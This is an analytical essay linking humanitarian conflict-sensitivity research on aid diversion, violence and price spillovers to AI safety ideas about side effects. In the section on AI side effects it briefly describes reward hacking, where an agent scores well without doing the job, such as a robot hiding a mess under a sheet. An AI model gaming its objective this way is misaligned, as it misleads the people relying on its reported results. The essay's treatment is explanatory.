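# What humanitarian conflict sensitivity teaches about the side effects of AI in fragile settings

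## Conflict sensitivity, AI in crises and the meaning of a side effect

Conflict sensitivity is the practice of analysing a conflict, working out how an aid programme affects it, and changing the programme to reduce harm and support peace. Relief and development agencies have developed it since the 1990s, after seeing food, jobs and money meant for civilians strengthen the warring parties. It applies in fragile settings, where violence, weak institutions or mass displacement leave people with little protection against further shocks.

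Agencies in fragile settings now also use artificial intelligence (AI), and AI researchers study a problem that looks much like the agencies' own. A machine can do exactly the task its designers set and still damage something they never thought to mention. Researchers call that damage a side effect.

### Do No Harm

The practice began in the early 1990s with the Local Capacities for Peace Project, also known as the Do No Harm project, a collaboration among international and local non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Its members knew that people in conflicts used aid for political and military advantage, and they wanted to understand how. *The Do No Harm Handbook* (CDA Collaborative Learning Projects, 2004) describes how they gathered field experience from many programmes and places and looked for patterns. Comparing cases this way is good for finding mechanisms, but it cannot show how often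 each one operates or how much of a given war it explains.

In very poor countries, an aid budget can be among the largest prizes available. In one project area in such a country, a single NGO provided 90% of all local employment for several years. In another, an NGO estimated that militias looted aid worth 400 million US dollars in one brief rampage.

The project concluded from such cases that particular decisions within a programme go wrong, never the whole programme, and this conclusion runs through all its later advice. Such a decision might be to hire from one group, rent a building from a particular landlord or work on one side of a front line. The remedy is usually to change that decision and keep the programme. Project members also held that giving no aid has effects, often bad ones, so an agency cannot avoid doing harm simply by staying away.

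The resulting framework, which Mary Anderson popularised in her 1999 book *Do No Harm*, distinguishes dividers from connectors. Dividers set groups in a conflict against each other, such as a land dispute or a discriminatory school system. Connectors still link those groups, such as a shared market. An agency works through a series of steps to see which of its decisions strengthen the dividers or weaken the connectors. Part of the effect comes from the agency's conduct. Hiring armed guards, for example, can lead onlookers to think it is legitimate to use weapons to decide who gets food. The more direct part comes from resource transfers, which are the goods, money, jobs, data and information that a programme brings into a place.

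People often use "Do No Harm" and "conflict sensitivity" interchangeably. *Conflict sensitivity/Do No Harm (DNH) in development, humanitarian, and peacebuilding practice*, by the three guest editors of a 2023 special issue of *Development in Practice*, distinguishes them. Do No Harm is the minimum standard of avoiding unintended harm, while conflict sensitivity also looks for chances to prevent or resolve conflict. Both terms now appear in funding applications, and donors require the practice, but the editors call its application "uneven at best" and its impact marginal. They also rejected several papers that used the terms without the framework. An AI project's promise to do no harm may not refer to the framework either, because people often use the phrase to mean only the old medical maxim.

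### Five ways that aid resources affect a conflict

Anderson and her colleagues sorted the effects of resource transfers into five channels:

- Theft: fighters steal aid and use it themselves, or sell it to buy weapons.
- Markets: aid changes prices, wages and profits, which can make either war or ordinary civilian work pay better.
- Distribution: aid that goes to some groups and not others can deepen a conflict when the line between them matches the line between the warring sides.
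- Substitution: aid that covers civilian needs frees local resources for war, and lets leaders drop their responsibility for civilians.
- Legitimisation: working with certain people, or accepting certain actions, gives them standing and sidelines others.

Only the first of these channels requires theft. The other four can operate even when every sack of grain reaches its intended household, so an agency that audits its deliveries and finds nothing missing has checked only one of the five. The effects can also be good. Distribution that deliberately crosses group lines can strengthen connectors, and aid can favour the peacetime economy over the war economy.

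### Less money and more AI

AI assistance, the use of AI to deliver or steer help in a crisis, has spread while aid budgets have shrunk. International humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025, to its lowest level in a decade, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary. Appeals coordinated by the United Nations (UN) raised $16.6 billion that year, 35% of the amount requested.

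The following year was hardly better. In its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, asked for $33 billion to help 135 million people, and prioritized $23 billion of it for 87 million people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reports that donors had covered 45% of the appeal by December, while Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) puts the share at about 71%. The two figures may have different denominators, since 45% of the full appeal is about $15 billion and 71% of the priority part is about $16 billion. Agencies reached 95 million people during the year, while 31 million with severe needs received nothing, according to allAfrica's *Humanitarians Seek $37 Billion for Aid Operations in 2027* (2026). For 2027, the UN is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million of the 234 million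 people who need it.

Planners have responded by shortening the lists. Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, describe how planners in June 2025 cut the number of people targeted so they could concentrate on the most acute needs. Who or what draws up a list matters more as the list gets shorter.

Jeannie Annan, head of research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large relief NGO, calls the unmet need caused by falling aid the moral case for AI in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026). She puts the fall in aid since 2024 at 25%. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* is less enthusiastic, describing AI as "the technology of humanitarian austerity".

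Much of the adoption has happened without any organisation deciding on it. A January 2026 survey drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, and Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) attributes most of the uptake to individuals picking up commercial tools. Some 95% of respondents used AI, but fewer than a quarter worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy, as the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative notes. Fewer than one in ten worked where AI was widely integrated, according to Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026). People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so the 95% is likely too high for the sector as a whole, but this bias does not as easily explain the gap between use and policy.

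### What the systems do

Information services are among the better documented uses. Annan reports that the IRC's Signpost has reached 20 million people, including nearly 591,000 who received one-to-one guidance from human moderators. Before using an AI assistant with these clients, the IRC tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, with staff scoring its answers. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because about one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every response before it reached a client and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

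The IRC has an AI mentor for teachers, aprendIA, that works over WhatsApp. Annan expects its reach in Nigeria to grow from almost a million children at the end of 2026 to 6.9 million two years later, at roughly $0.20 per child. These figures don't measure how much the children learn.

Other systems affect who receives aid. *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024), a survey of the field, describes models that predict some kinds of need so that agencies can target help more precisely or send it sooner. The IRC is preparing a pilot in Somalia that uses satellite imagery to find children who never appeared in a census, so that vaccinators can reach them. Annan hopes it will find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter.

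AI is also used to track displacement, though much of what is called forecasting is closer to fast observation. The UN initiative Disha analyses anonymised mobile phone data to see where people are fleeing during a disaster, and compares satellite images from before and after to estimate damage to buildings, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Predicting where people will go next is harder, and Spencer (2024) placed it among the less frequent and arguably riskier applications. The IRC is testing a more modest kind of prediction, using rainfall and displacement signals to act before cases of child malnutrition surge.

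The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, already delivers aid in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda with Sherps, amphibious vehicles that can cross swamps and flooded rivers. After losing a number of drivers, it asked the German Aerospace Centre to make the vehicles steerable from a distance. A person in a shipping container somewhere safe would drive the last and most dangerous stretch, with AI helping to process camera and sensor data. Engineers have run tests in Germany and plan a field trial in Uganda in 2028. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the work, told the news agency AFP that full autonomy would be possible, but that no algorithm could safely handle a vehicle suddenly surrounded by desperately hungry people.

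In most of these systems, then, a person still stands between the machine and the world, at least on paper.

### What AI researchers mean by a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the usual starting point for AI research on side effects. It describes a robot that must carry a box across a room. Its designers score the robot with a formula, called an objective function, that counts only whether the box arrives. A vase of water stands in the way. Going around it takes slightly longer, and the formula gives no credit for leaving it intact, so the robot will probably knock it over.

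The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list in advance everything else the robot might damage, such as walls it might scrape and sockets it might short out. A formula that covers only one part of the world gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it will cause a large disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expect such disruptions to be bad on average because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want, an assumption that is safer in an office than in a war.

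For both fields, a side effect can be defined as a change that an agent or programme causes but that is not part of its goal. Some side effects are welcome, and Amodei and colleagues see no need to avoid one that everyone likes. They treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the economic term for harms to other people. The concern here is harmful side effects.

Side effects differ from what the same researchers call reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the job, like a cleaning robot that covers the mess with a sheet. An aid programme that pads its distribution figures does much the same. But when a programme gives free grain to hungry people and the price falls so far that nearby farmers stop planting, the programme has done its job, and the harm to the farmers is a side effect.

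People in both fields found early on that "causes" is the hard word in the definition. CDA Collaborative Learning Projects separates events that aid does not affect, events that would have happened anyway but that aid influences, and events that aid brings about. For the same purpose, AI researchers need a baseline against which to measure an agent's effects, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Without a baseline, a penalty for changing the surroundings would also apply to changes the agent had no part in.

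The two fields can learn from each other because they describe the same failure, in which a capable agent pursues a good goal, succeeds, and damages something the goal leaves out. CDA Collaborative Learning Projects describes aid in almost these terms, noting that a project may do the good it intended while part of its decision-making worsens the conflict. This can happen without anyone being careless or malicious. Competence may even add to the damage, since an agency that employs most of a district can disrupt far more than one that employs a dozen people. The evidence differs, though, because the aid cases are real and their causes are hard to isolate, while the robot is imaginary and its objective can be written down exactly.

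Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only make recommendations typically have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control things directly. By that standard, most AI assistance looks fairly safe. But when an aid agency has a fleet of trucks and too little food, a recommendation may determine which villages get food.

The safeguards described so far also cover little beyond the effects on the user. Staff scored Signpost's assistant on whether its answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. These are sensible standards, but all three concern the person asking the question. For the Somali pilot, Annan names two gains, more children found and a lower cost per child. A map of where uncounted families have settled is also a resource transfer, and neither measure would change if an armed group obtained the map.

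## How armed groups take or attack aid, and whether aid increases violence

Relief goods often cross poorly governed territory, where armed groups can take a share. These groups can also attack a programme because they expect it to help the other side. Aid workers have described both problems for decades, but economists still disagree about whether aid makes wars worse on average.

### How aid can feed violence

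Researchers call the looting and taxing of aid predation. It often starts at a roadblock, where fighters charge an agency for safe passage or empty its trucks. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) collects many of the best-known accounts. In Somalia in the early 1990s, armed groups took between 20 and 80% of food shipments and traded the food for weapons in Ethiopia. The wide range suggests that the losses were probably not counted carefully. In the Biafran war of the late 1960s, the rebel leader Odumegwu Ojukwu would accept aid only on his own planes. He charged the agencies for the flights and filled the spare space with arms.

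Much of what armed groups take from aid is never recorded as a loss. Zürcher (2020), in *The impact of development aid on organised violence*, describes contractors who paid insurgents for permission to work and then passed the cost on to the aid agency as overhead. Other contractors hired armed guards from villages with ties to the insurgency, and part of the wages ended up with the fighters. Even aid that reaches the right household gives armed groups more to tax. The Taliban collected such a tax in Afghanistan, called ushr, a traditional Islamic levy of a tenth of the harvest.

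An armed group that takes aid can use the proceeds to keep going when it might otherwise have run short. Groups may also fight each other, or the government, for control of the places where aid arrives.

Insurgents may sabotage an aid project even when it contains nothing worth stealing. A new clinic or irrigation channel may win villagers over to the government, and those villagers may then tell its soldiers where the insurgents are. This gives the insurgents a reason to attack the project, the officials behind it or the villagers who cooperate.

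Insurgents may instead let in the projects they can tax, ban the ones that would extend the government's reach, and hold violence down so that the money keeps coming, which Zürcher calls gate-keeping. None of the studies in his review tested for it directly, though he thinks several of their results are compatible with it. If he is right, a district may be quiet because insurgents are profiting from aid, and a donor could easily mistake the low violence for a sign that its aid is working.

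### How aid can lower violence

Aid can also make fighting less attractive. A young man with a steady wage gives up more by joining a rebellion, which economists call a higher opportunity cost. The largest test is India's rural employment guarantee, which promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year and has reached as many as 47.9 million households in a year. Zürcher reports that Aditya Dasgupta and colleagues found the program cut violent incidents and deaths in India's Maoist conflict by roughly half. The effect was largest where the rains had failed and farm wages had presumably fallen.

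Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann studied the same scheme and found more violence in the short run, mostly from police attacks on the Maoists. Dasgupta's team attributed the different result to the other study's use of English-language news, which reports little from the countryside. Much smaller job programmes have had less effect. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan, now at the IRC, tested one with high-risk men in Liberia. It improved their work and incomes but did not change their attitudes to violence.

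Police attacks might have risen because villagers had begun informing on insurgents. In what researchers call the information model, people who value a project tell the government what they know about insurgents, which makes the army more effective. There is little evidence that people do this. Studies that invoke the model mostly show that violence moved in the direction it predicts. The one researcher in Zürcher's sample who asked people about it, in the Afghan city of Marjah, found nobody who had seen such an exchange.

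Aid can also reduce violence by addressing a grievance, such as when a neglected minority gets services and a say in local decisions, or by improving people's opinion of the government. But strong enough insurgents can interrupt any of these processes, and they have more reason to try when a project helps the government more.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in and around the Rwandan government organised the murder of 800,000 to one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, then won the war. Many of the officials and soldiers responsible for the genocide fled to Tanzania and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), along with hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians. Some civilians were threatened into leaving, and others left because they feared reprisals.

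Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical relief organisation made up of national sections, worked in the Rwandan refugee camps. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) reconstructs MSF's arguments from internal messages, press reports and later interviews. It is MSF's history of itself, though a frank one.

At Benaco, the first big camp in Tanzania, aid agencies grouped refugees by their home communes, which left the old mayors in charge. The mayors drew up the lists of recipients and organised the distribution of WFP's food. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid some of the mayors $24 a month as assistants. It also hired 300 Rwandans, chosen by the camp leaders, to keep order.

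By June the mayors had listed 340,000 people. MSF had just vaccinated the camp's children against measles, and it used the number of doses and a coverage survey to estimate the real population at 200,000 to 220,000. Nicolas de Torrenté, an administrator with the French section, watched trucks bring food into the camp and leave full again. He later saw sacks of the food on sale in the market at Mwanza.

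De Torrenté recalled that the staff had heard about the genocide and could see that the refugees were unusually well organised, but at first few of them connected the two. He remembered shaking hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer. The staff were preoccupied with disease and malnutrition, having seen Burundian refugees go hungry the year before when food deliveries broke down. The mayors' control also made the work easier, and the measles campaign reached about 90% of the children.

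Senior staff who visited in early June told the team who it was working with. On 15 June, several thousand refugees with clubs and machetes surrounded UNHCR's tent and forced the agency to let Jean-Baptiste Gatete, known as an organiser of the genocide, stay in the camp. MSF's operations directors met in Paris the same day and recorded that local leaders had total control of the population. So MSF's headquarters understood the problem a month before a much larger wave of refugees reached Goma, in Zaire.

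The agencies stopped work in protest, and MSF's foreign staff stayed out for a week while its Rwandan staff kept services running. The French section set conditions for its return, including a census, a neutral police force and the exclusion of leaders responsible for the genocide. A census in early July cut the number of people receiving food from 350,000 to 230,000, and Gatete left for an unknown destination, but the other leaders kept control of the camp.

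Cholera took up everyone's attention around Goma until August. By then, soldiers of the defeated army were overseeing food distribution at the Mugunga camp with lists of names, and a UNHCR official estimated that they took 40 to 60% of the aid. At the Katale camp, agencies were handing out food for 220,000 people, although one NGO coordinator thought no more than 140,000 lived there. Even so, 10% were malnourished, a problem that sending more food would not have solved.

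### Why MSF split

In mid-October 1994, coordinators from all the sections met in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Nearly everyone thought the situation was unacceptable. Their draft list of reasons to withdraw included clear diversion of aid to a military system and a failure to reach the most vulnerable. But Hanna Nolan of the Dutch section, preparing colleagues for the meeting, had written of the abuse of relief that "we cannot prove anything at the moment". The coordinators agreed to lobby governments for six weeks and then reassess. Two weeks later, the French section's board voted to leave within a month.

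The French section argued that the medical emergency was over and that it had no mandate except the one it gave itself. It thought its presence gave legitimacy to men who had committed genocide. Dominique Martin, one of its programme managers, considered the diversion of aid secondary and thought that a section that objected only to diversion would have to stay once it secured a census.

The Dutch section answered that it was still reaching women and children, that it provided medical care and no food, and that further lobbying might work. The Belgian section kept withdrawal as a last resort and meanwhile tried to reduce the leaders' control over aid. José Antonio Bastos, who coordinated the Spanish section in Tanzania, worried about punishing the innocent. He estimated that a camp complex of 400,000 refugees might contain 50,000 militiamen.

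The sections disagreed partly on moral grounds, which no evidence could have settled, and partly about what leaving would achieve. Fiona Terry, the French section's coordinator in Tanzania, supported withdrawal but was dismayed by the vote. She wrote to Paris that if the other sections took over the French clinics, "we will only look stupid". She had a point, because the leaders lose little when one agency among many leaves. Its departure mattered mainly as a way to press governments to act. NGOs in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the refugees, but they did not get one.

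The French section left Zaire in November 1994 and Tanzania in December. The Belgian and Dutch sections saw no improvement and ended their programmes a year later. Hutu extremists taxed the refugees, rebuilt their forces in the camps and raided Rwanda. According to Nunn and Qian, this contributed to the two Congo wars that followed.

The camps are strong evidence that aid can help a defeated army recover, but weaker evidence about aid in general. The army arrived with the refugees, and its allies ran the distribution from the first day. In most wars, armed groups have more difficulty getting aid.

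### What 34 cases add up to

Zürcher, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, looked for studies that could estimate what would have happened without the aid. He screened 11,343 studies and kept 32. After he merged updated versions of the same work, they covered 34 cases. Aid increased violence in 14 of these, had no effect in eight, reduced violence in seven, and had effects that varied with the circumstances in five. He concludes that aid in conflict regions is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it.

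I would lean on that conclusion only lightly.

Twenty of the 34 cases showed no straightforward increase in violence. Most of the evidence comes from Afghanistan and Iraq (21 of the 36 cases before some were merged), where the army that paid for the aid was often fighting in the war. Nine of the 36 concern the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which gave American officers money for local projects. Counting studies also gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones.

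The findings on humanitarian and food aid are more worrying for relief agencies. All five studies, which together covered many countries, found that this aid made violence worse. But one of them found that aid shortened the peace only after wars that ended in outright victory, and had no effect after negotiated settlements or stalemates.

No type of aid in the review was reliably safe, and Zürcher thinks the setting matters more than the type. He expects aid to calm a conflict when:

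- a respected authority distributes it fairly and openly;
- local people value it, ideally because it brings work;
- the people who receive it are not split into rival factions;
- the project is small and simple, and the community takes part;
- the insurgents are local, fight mainly over grievances and are too weak to sabotage it.

Decent evidence supports some of these conditions. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Program gave villages grants of about $30,000 for projects they chose themselves, and researchers picked 250 of 500 villages by lot to take part. Security improved in eight of the ten districts in the experiment, but not in the two near Pakistan, where violence was already higher and fighters could cross the border. Renard Sexton studied the American officers' fund, also in Afghanistan, and found that spending reduced violence in districts that pro-government forces controlled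 and increased it in contested ones.

Zürcher admits that the studies rarely test his conditions directly and that countries at war hardly ever meet them all. The list is also somewhat circular, since a place with a respected authority, a united population and weak insurgents is already close to peace. It is more useful for spotting risks than for planning how to reduce violence.

### Food aid and the American wheat harvest

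Nunn and Qian tried to measure the average effect of food aid on conflict across the world. Comparing countries that receive a lot of food aid with countries that receive little doesn't isolate this effect, because donors send food in response to war and sometimes withdraw it for the same reason. In their data, this comparison shows almost no relationship between American food aid and conflict.

"US Food Aid and Civil Conflict" uses the American wheat harvest as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much aid a country gets but affects war in no other way. For decades the US government bought wheat from farmers at a set price, stored the surplus and shipped much of it abroad as food aid the following year. Good weather in the United States therefore meant more wheat for regular recipients such as Bangladesh and Haiti, whatever was happening there. The paper compares these recipients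 with countries that rarely received American food.

The calculation has two stages, which in simplified form are:

*food aid = a × (last year's US wheat harvest × share of years in which the country received US food aid) + controls*

*conflict = b × (food aid predicted by the first equation) + controls*

The conflict variable equals one if a country had a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths that year, and zero otherwise. The controls remove permanent differences between countries and anything that affected a whole region in a given year. The main estimate is *b*, the effect of extra aid on the chance of conflict.

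Across 125 countries from 1971 to 2006, an extra 1,000 tonnes of wheat aid raised the chance of civil conflict by 0.25 percentage points. For a country with average aid and average conflict, a 10% increase in food aid raised the chance by about 0.7 percentage points, from 17.6%. Aid made existing conflicts last longer but had little effect on whether new ones began. The increase in conflict seemed confined to countries with a recent history of civil war.

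This fits the stories about looted convoys, but Nunn and Qian did not measure looting. Their estimate also covers only aid that rises and falls with American surpluses. Food that an agency sends for a particular emergency might have a different effect.

### The dispute over the result

Christian and Barrett (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*. They point out that the same data are also consistent with war attracting aid. American wheat production happened to be high during an era when wars were common in the developing world, and the United States sent more food to the countries that were fighting.

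Thirty-six years of data may be too few to rule out a coincidence. Wheat production and conflict both change slowly, so a high year usually follows another high year, and 36 years may contain only one or two real rises and falls. Two series that move this slowly can easily line up by chance. Statisticians have known about such spurious regressions since the 1920s.

The method can then mislead. In effect, it divides the link between harvests and conflict by the link between harvests and aid. Suppose that harvests have no influence on aid but happen to rise along with conflict, and that donors send *r* extra tonnes of food for each extra unit of conflict. Harvests will then appear to move with conflict, and *r* times as strongly with aid, so the division gives 1/*r*. Christian and Barrett's equations lead to exactly this result. The number is positive, but it reflects only how donors respond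 to war and contains no information about how aid affects it.

Comparing regular with occasional recipients does not necessarily help, because the wave of wars may have hit the regular recipients harder. Nunn and Qian's method could therefore have produced a similar answer even if food aid had no effect, though this does not prove that they are wrong.

Other researchers have reanalyzed the data, with different results. Chu, Henderson and Wang (2017), in *The Robust Relationship Between US Food Aid and Civil Conflict (replication data)*, reproduced the finding and then re-estimated it with a more flexible method that assumes less about the shape of the relationship. The original model held up, which is reassuring about the shape. But the new method uses the same 36 years of data, so it cannot show whether the trends in wheat and conflict coincided by chance.

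USAID, then the US government's aid agency, disputed the finding in a technical brief. Researchers at the University of Maryland dropped the years 1971 to 1974, for which the wheat data are patchy, and accounted for other influences such as rebels' domestic funding and wars in neighboring countries. According to Environmental Peacebuilding's *Crunching the Numbers on Climate Change, Conflict, and Food Aid*, the link between food aid and the length of conflicts was then no longer statistically significant. USAID had an interest in the answer because it ran much of the food aid in question, but a result that depends on four early years is still fragile.

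Newer work avoids the harvest problem by looking at much smaller areas. In *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics*, Bitzer, Dannemann and Gören (2025) divided Africa into cells a quarter of a degree across and tracked them monthly from 1995 to 2020. Conflict became more likely in a cell immediately after a World Bank project began there, and the effect was still visible five years later. The effect was strongest for protests and riots, while conflicts involving rebel groups showed no such increase. Bitzer and colleagues suggest that people may be protesting over who gets the money.

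That may also explain why Kai Gehring and colleagues, whose study is in Zürcher's review, found that World Bank aid in Africa reduced violence, which they measured by deaths in battle. A project could plausibly set off more demonstrations but fewer battles, and whether aid increased conflict would then depend on which of the two a study counted.

This research makes it hard to dismiss the idea that aid sometimes prolongs wars, but it does not provide a figure that an agency could use to decide whether to send a particular convoy.

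### Two programmes in the Philippines

Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied two aid programmes in the same country and got opposite results. Zürcher summarises both studies.

The first, *Aid under Fire* (2014), studied a programme in which villages met, decided what they needed and competed for grants to build it. Only municipalities below a poverty cut-off could take part, so Crost and his colleagues compared those that just qualified with those that just missed. The two groups should otherwise have been nearly identical. Casualties rose where the programme went ahead, but by fewer than three extra deaths over three years in a municipality of about 30,000 people.

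Most of the increase came early, before the programme had paid out any money, and it was largest among government forces whom insurgents had attacked. There was no grant money to loot yet, so the attacks look like sabotage by people who expected the programme to make the government popular.

Their 2016 study examined cash payments to poor households that kept their children in school and took them for medical care. The World Bank had set up a trial that randomly divided 130 villages into those that received the payments and those that did not. Within a year, the villages with payments had fewer violent incidents and, by the army's assessment, less insurgent influence. Higher incomes may have made recruits harder to find, or villagers may have given the army more information, and the data fit both explanations.

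One plausible reason for the difference is that the village programme gave insurgents an easier target. It involved public meetings and a long gap between announcement and construction, whereas cash goes to households one at a time. But the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, killed more civilians after a similar cash programme there, so the form of the aid cannot fully explain the difference. Zürcher suggests that the Philippine army may have been better at using what villagers told it.

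The effect of aid on violence also depends on which insurgents are involved. Jean-Louis Arcand and colleagues studied the same village programme but looked at the country's two main rebellions separately. Violence by the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fights on behalf of a Muslim minority, fell by 35%, while violence by the communist New People's Army rose by 41%, a difference that an evaluation reporting only the national average would have missed. Arcand and colleagues argue that the programme answered some of the Moro group's grievances, while the communists saw it as a threat to their support.

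### What armed groups could do with AI assistance

None of these studies involved AI, so any lessons for AI assistance are inferences. But armed groups respond to what agencies do, and AI changes some of that.

A route-planning system that learns from past deliveries will favour roads where trucks arrived safely. Where insurgents practise gate-keeping, those may be the roads where somebody is paying them. The system would then send more aid past the same checkpoints, and its good safety record would not show the payments. An agency could reduce this risk by recording what drivers and contractors pay along the way as well as whether the trucks arrive, although contractors have good reason to hide what they pay.

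Forecasts of displacement raise the same timing problem as in the Philippines, where attacks rose before the money came. Anyone who learns that thousands of people will soon reach a district can expect food to follow. An armed group that saw the forecast, or noticed an agency filling warehouses because of it, could get there first. Reed Wood and Emily Molfino, in another study Zürcher reviewed, found that rebels and governments in sub-Saharan Africa fought more often in areas to which donors had committed humanitarian aid. Keeping forecasts secret, however, would prevent other agencies and the displaced people from using them.

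Equipment can be worth more to fighters than the food it carries. Nunn and Qian note that MSF's Dutch section, working in Chad and Darfur in 2008, warned that stolen vehicles and communications equipment increased armed groups' capacity to wage war. WFP's remotely steered Sherp is both a vehicle and a piece of communications equipment. It would keep drivers out of danger, but nobody on board could negotiate at a roadblock, and fighters might be more willing to take a vehicle with no one inside.

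Information services could put their users at risk. Michael Weintraub, who studied the Colombian programme, thinks the FARC killed civilians because it suspected them of informing, though he had no direct evidence that anyone had informed. Insurgents could, on equally weak grounds, suspect people who regularly message an aid agency's chatbot, even if nobody seizes its data.

AI could also make some theft of aid harder. At Benaco, an independent count removed about 120,000 people from the food lists, and satellite images might have exposed the inflated figures sooner than a measles campaign did. But most of the same leaders still controlled the camp after the count, and a faster one probably wouldn't have changed that.

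## How aid harms people it leaves out

Most programmes help only some of the people living nearby. The rest still buy food in the same markets, look for the same jobs and watch who gets help. Programmes affect them through prices, pay and the way agencies choose recipients. Economists call these effects spillovers.

### Egg prices in the Philippines

Pantawid, the Philippine cash programme that was followed by less violence, also harmed children whose families were not poor enough to qualify. Its payments were worth nearly a quarter of a poor family's income. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* that stunting, which means that a child is too short for their age, rose by 11 percentage points among the ineligible children. This was a 34% increase, so the rate must have gone from roughly 32% to 43%. The harm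 was still there two and a half years after the programme began.

These families were not well off, since the cut-off was about $2.15 per person per day. The World Bank's *In Fighting Poverty, Cash Transfer Programs Should Be Wary of Negative Spillovers* (2019) reports that severe stunting fell by 40% among recipients' children, so an evaluation that measured only recipients would have found a success.

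Filmer and his colleagues trace the harm to food prices. Families with more money buy more eggs, but eggs break and spoil, so traders can't quickly bring in more from far away. Rice and sugar are easier to transport, and their prices did not change. *Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025), a review of 12 studies, reports that egg prices rose by 6% in villages where more than 65% of households qualified. Across all the villages, the rise was 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

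A 6% rise in egg prices seems a small cause for so much stunting, though in a few villages the rise was as much as 25%. Other foods probably contributed, because national price data show that perishable foods in general became more expensive as the programme expanded. The evidence that prices caused the stunting is weaker than the evidence that both went up. It is also unclear how widespread the harm was. The published abstract gives the 34% figure for non-recipient children and adds that the effects were larger in more remote areas and where the income boost was greater. *When Does Cash Affect Prices*, written by one of the paper's authors for the Center for Global Development, places the increase in the villages with the highest coverage.

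### Why coverage and remoteness matter

Cash raises the price of something when it adds a lot to demand and sellers cannot easily supply more. For small changes, the standard approximation is:

*% rise in price = % rise in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

An elasticity measures how strongly people respond to price. If the supply elasticity is 2, a price rise of 1% leads sellers to offer 2% more. Suppose that cash raises the demand for both rice and eggs by 10%, and that buyers of each have a demand elasticity of 0.5. Traders can truck in rice easily, so its supply elasticity might be 9.5, and its price rises by 1%. Eggs in a remote village might have a supply elasticity of 0.5, and their price rises by 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

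The share of households that receive aid affects how much it adds to local income. In a typical Pantawid village, 65% of households qualified for payments worth almost a quarter of their income, which added about 15% to total village income. The same payments to 30% of households would have added about 7%. Remoteness affects how well the supply of goods can keep up with the extra spending, because goods arrive slowly and few traders compete to bring them.

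The World Bank article reports that the conditions behind the Philippine harm held for only about 4% of the country's households. That is reassuring for a national welfare programme, but less so for relief agencies, which often work in places that are both remote and very poor. Fighting can also make a well-connected town remote by closing its road.

### Food boxes and cash in Mexico

An agency that hands out food adds to supply as well as demand, so prices may fall. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, tested this in about 200 poor Mexican villages. A random draw determined whether each village received cash, monthly boxes of packaged food or nothing. The boxes, worth about $20 a month, held foods like rice, vegetable oil and canned fish.

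The food boxes lowered the local price of the foods they contained by 3.7%, and the effect lasted as long as the researchers had data, up to 22 months. Cash had no detectable effect on prices, even though 89% of households qualified. High coverage alone was therefore not enough to cause inflation, which makes sense for packaged food that keeps for months.

The effects were larger in the poorer and more remote villages. Boxes left the prices of the goods in them 5% lower than cash did, and cash raised food prices overall by about 1.5%, although these estimates are imprecise. Cunha and colleagues calculate that the lower prices gave people buying food in such villages a benefit worth an extra 14% of the transfer.

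People selling food were affected in the opposite way. An agency that chooses between food and cash for a remote district is partly choosing whether buyers or sellers bear the cost. Letting sellers bear it may not always be wrong. The Mexican villages had few shops, so some of what shopkeepers lost was probably extra profit they had made because they faced little competition. A small farmer with grain to sell after a bad year is unlikely to have such profit to lose.

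### Local gains in Kenya

Cash can also help people who don't receive it. The best evidence comes from western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. For *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2019), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues randomly varied how many villages in each area received the money. At its peak, the programme added more than 15% to the local economy.

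Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more, about the same gain as recipients. Recipients had spent their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages. The researchers estimate that each dollar of cash raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Average prices rose by only 0.1%. Co-author Paul Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and was its unpaid chairman, but random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result.

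Businesses seem to have had time to spare, since the average one outside farming saw only 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without hiring anyone or buying a second mill. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds an economic model around this idle capacity. The model predicts smaller gains in cities, where less capacity sits idle.

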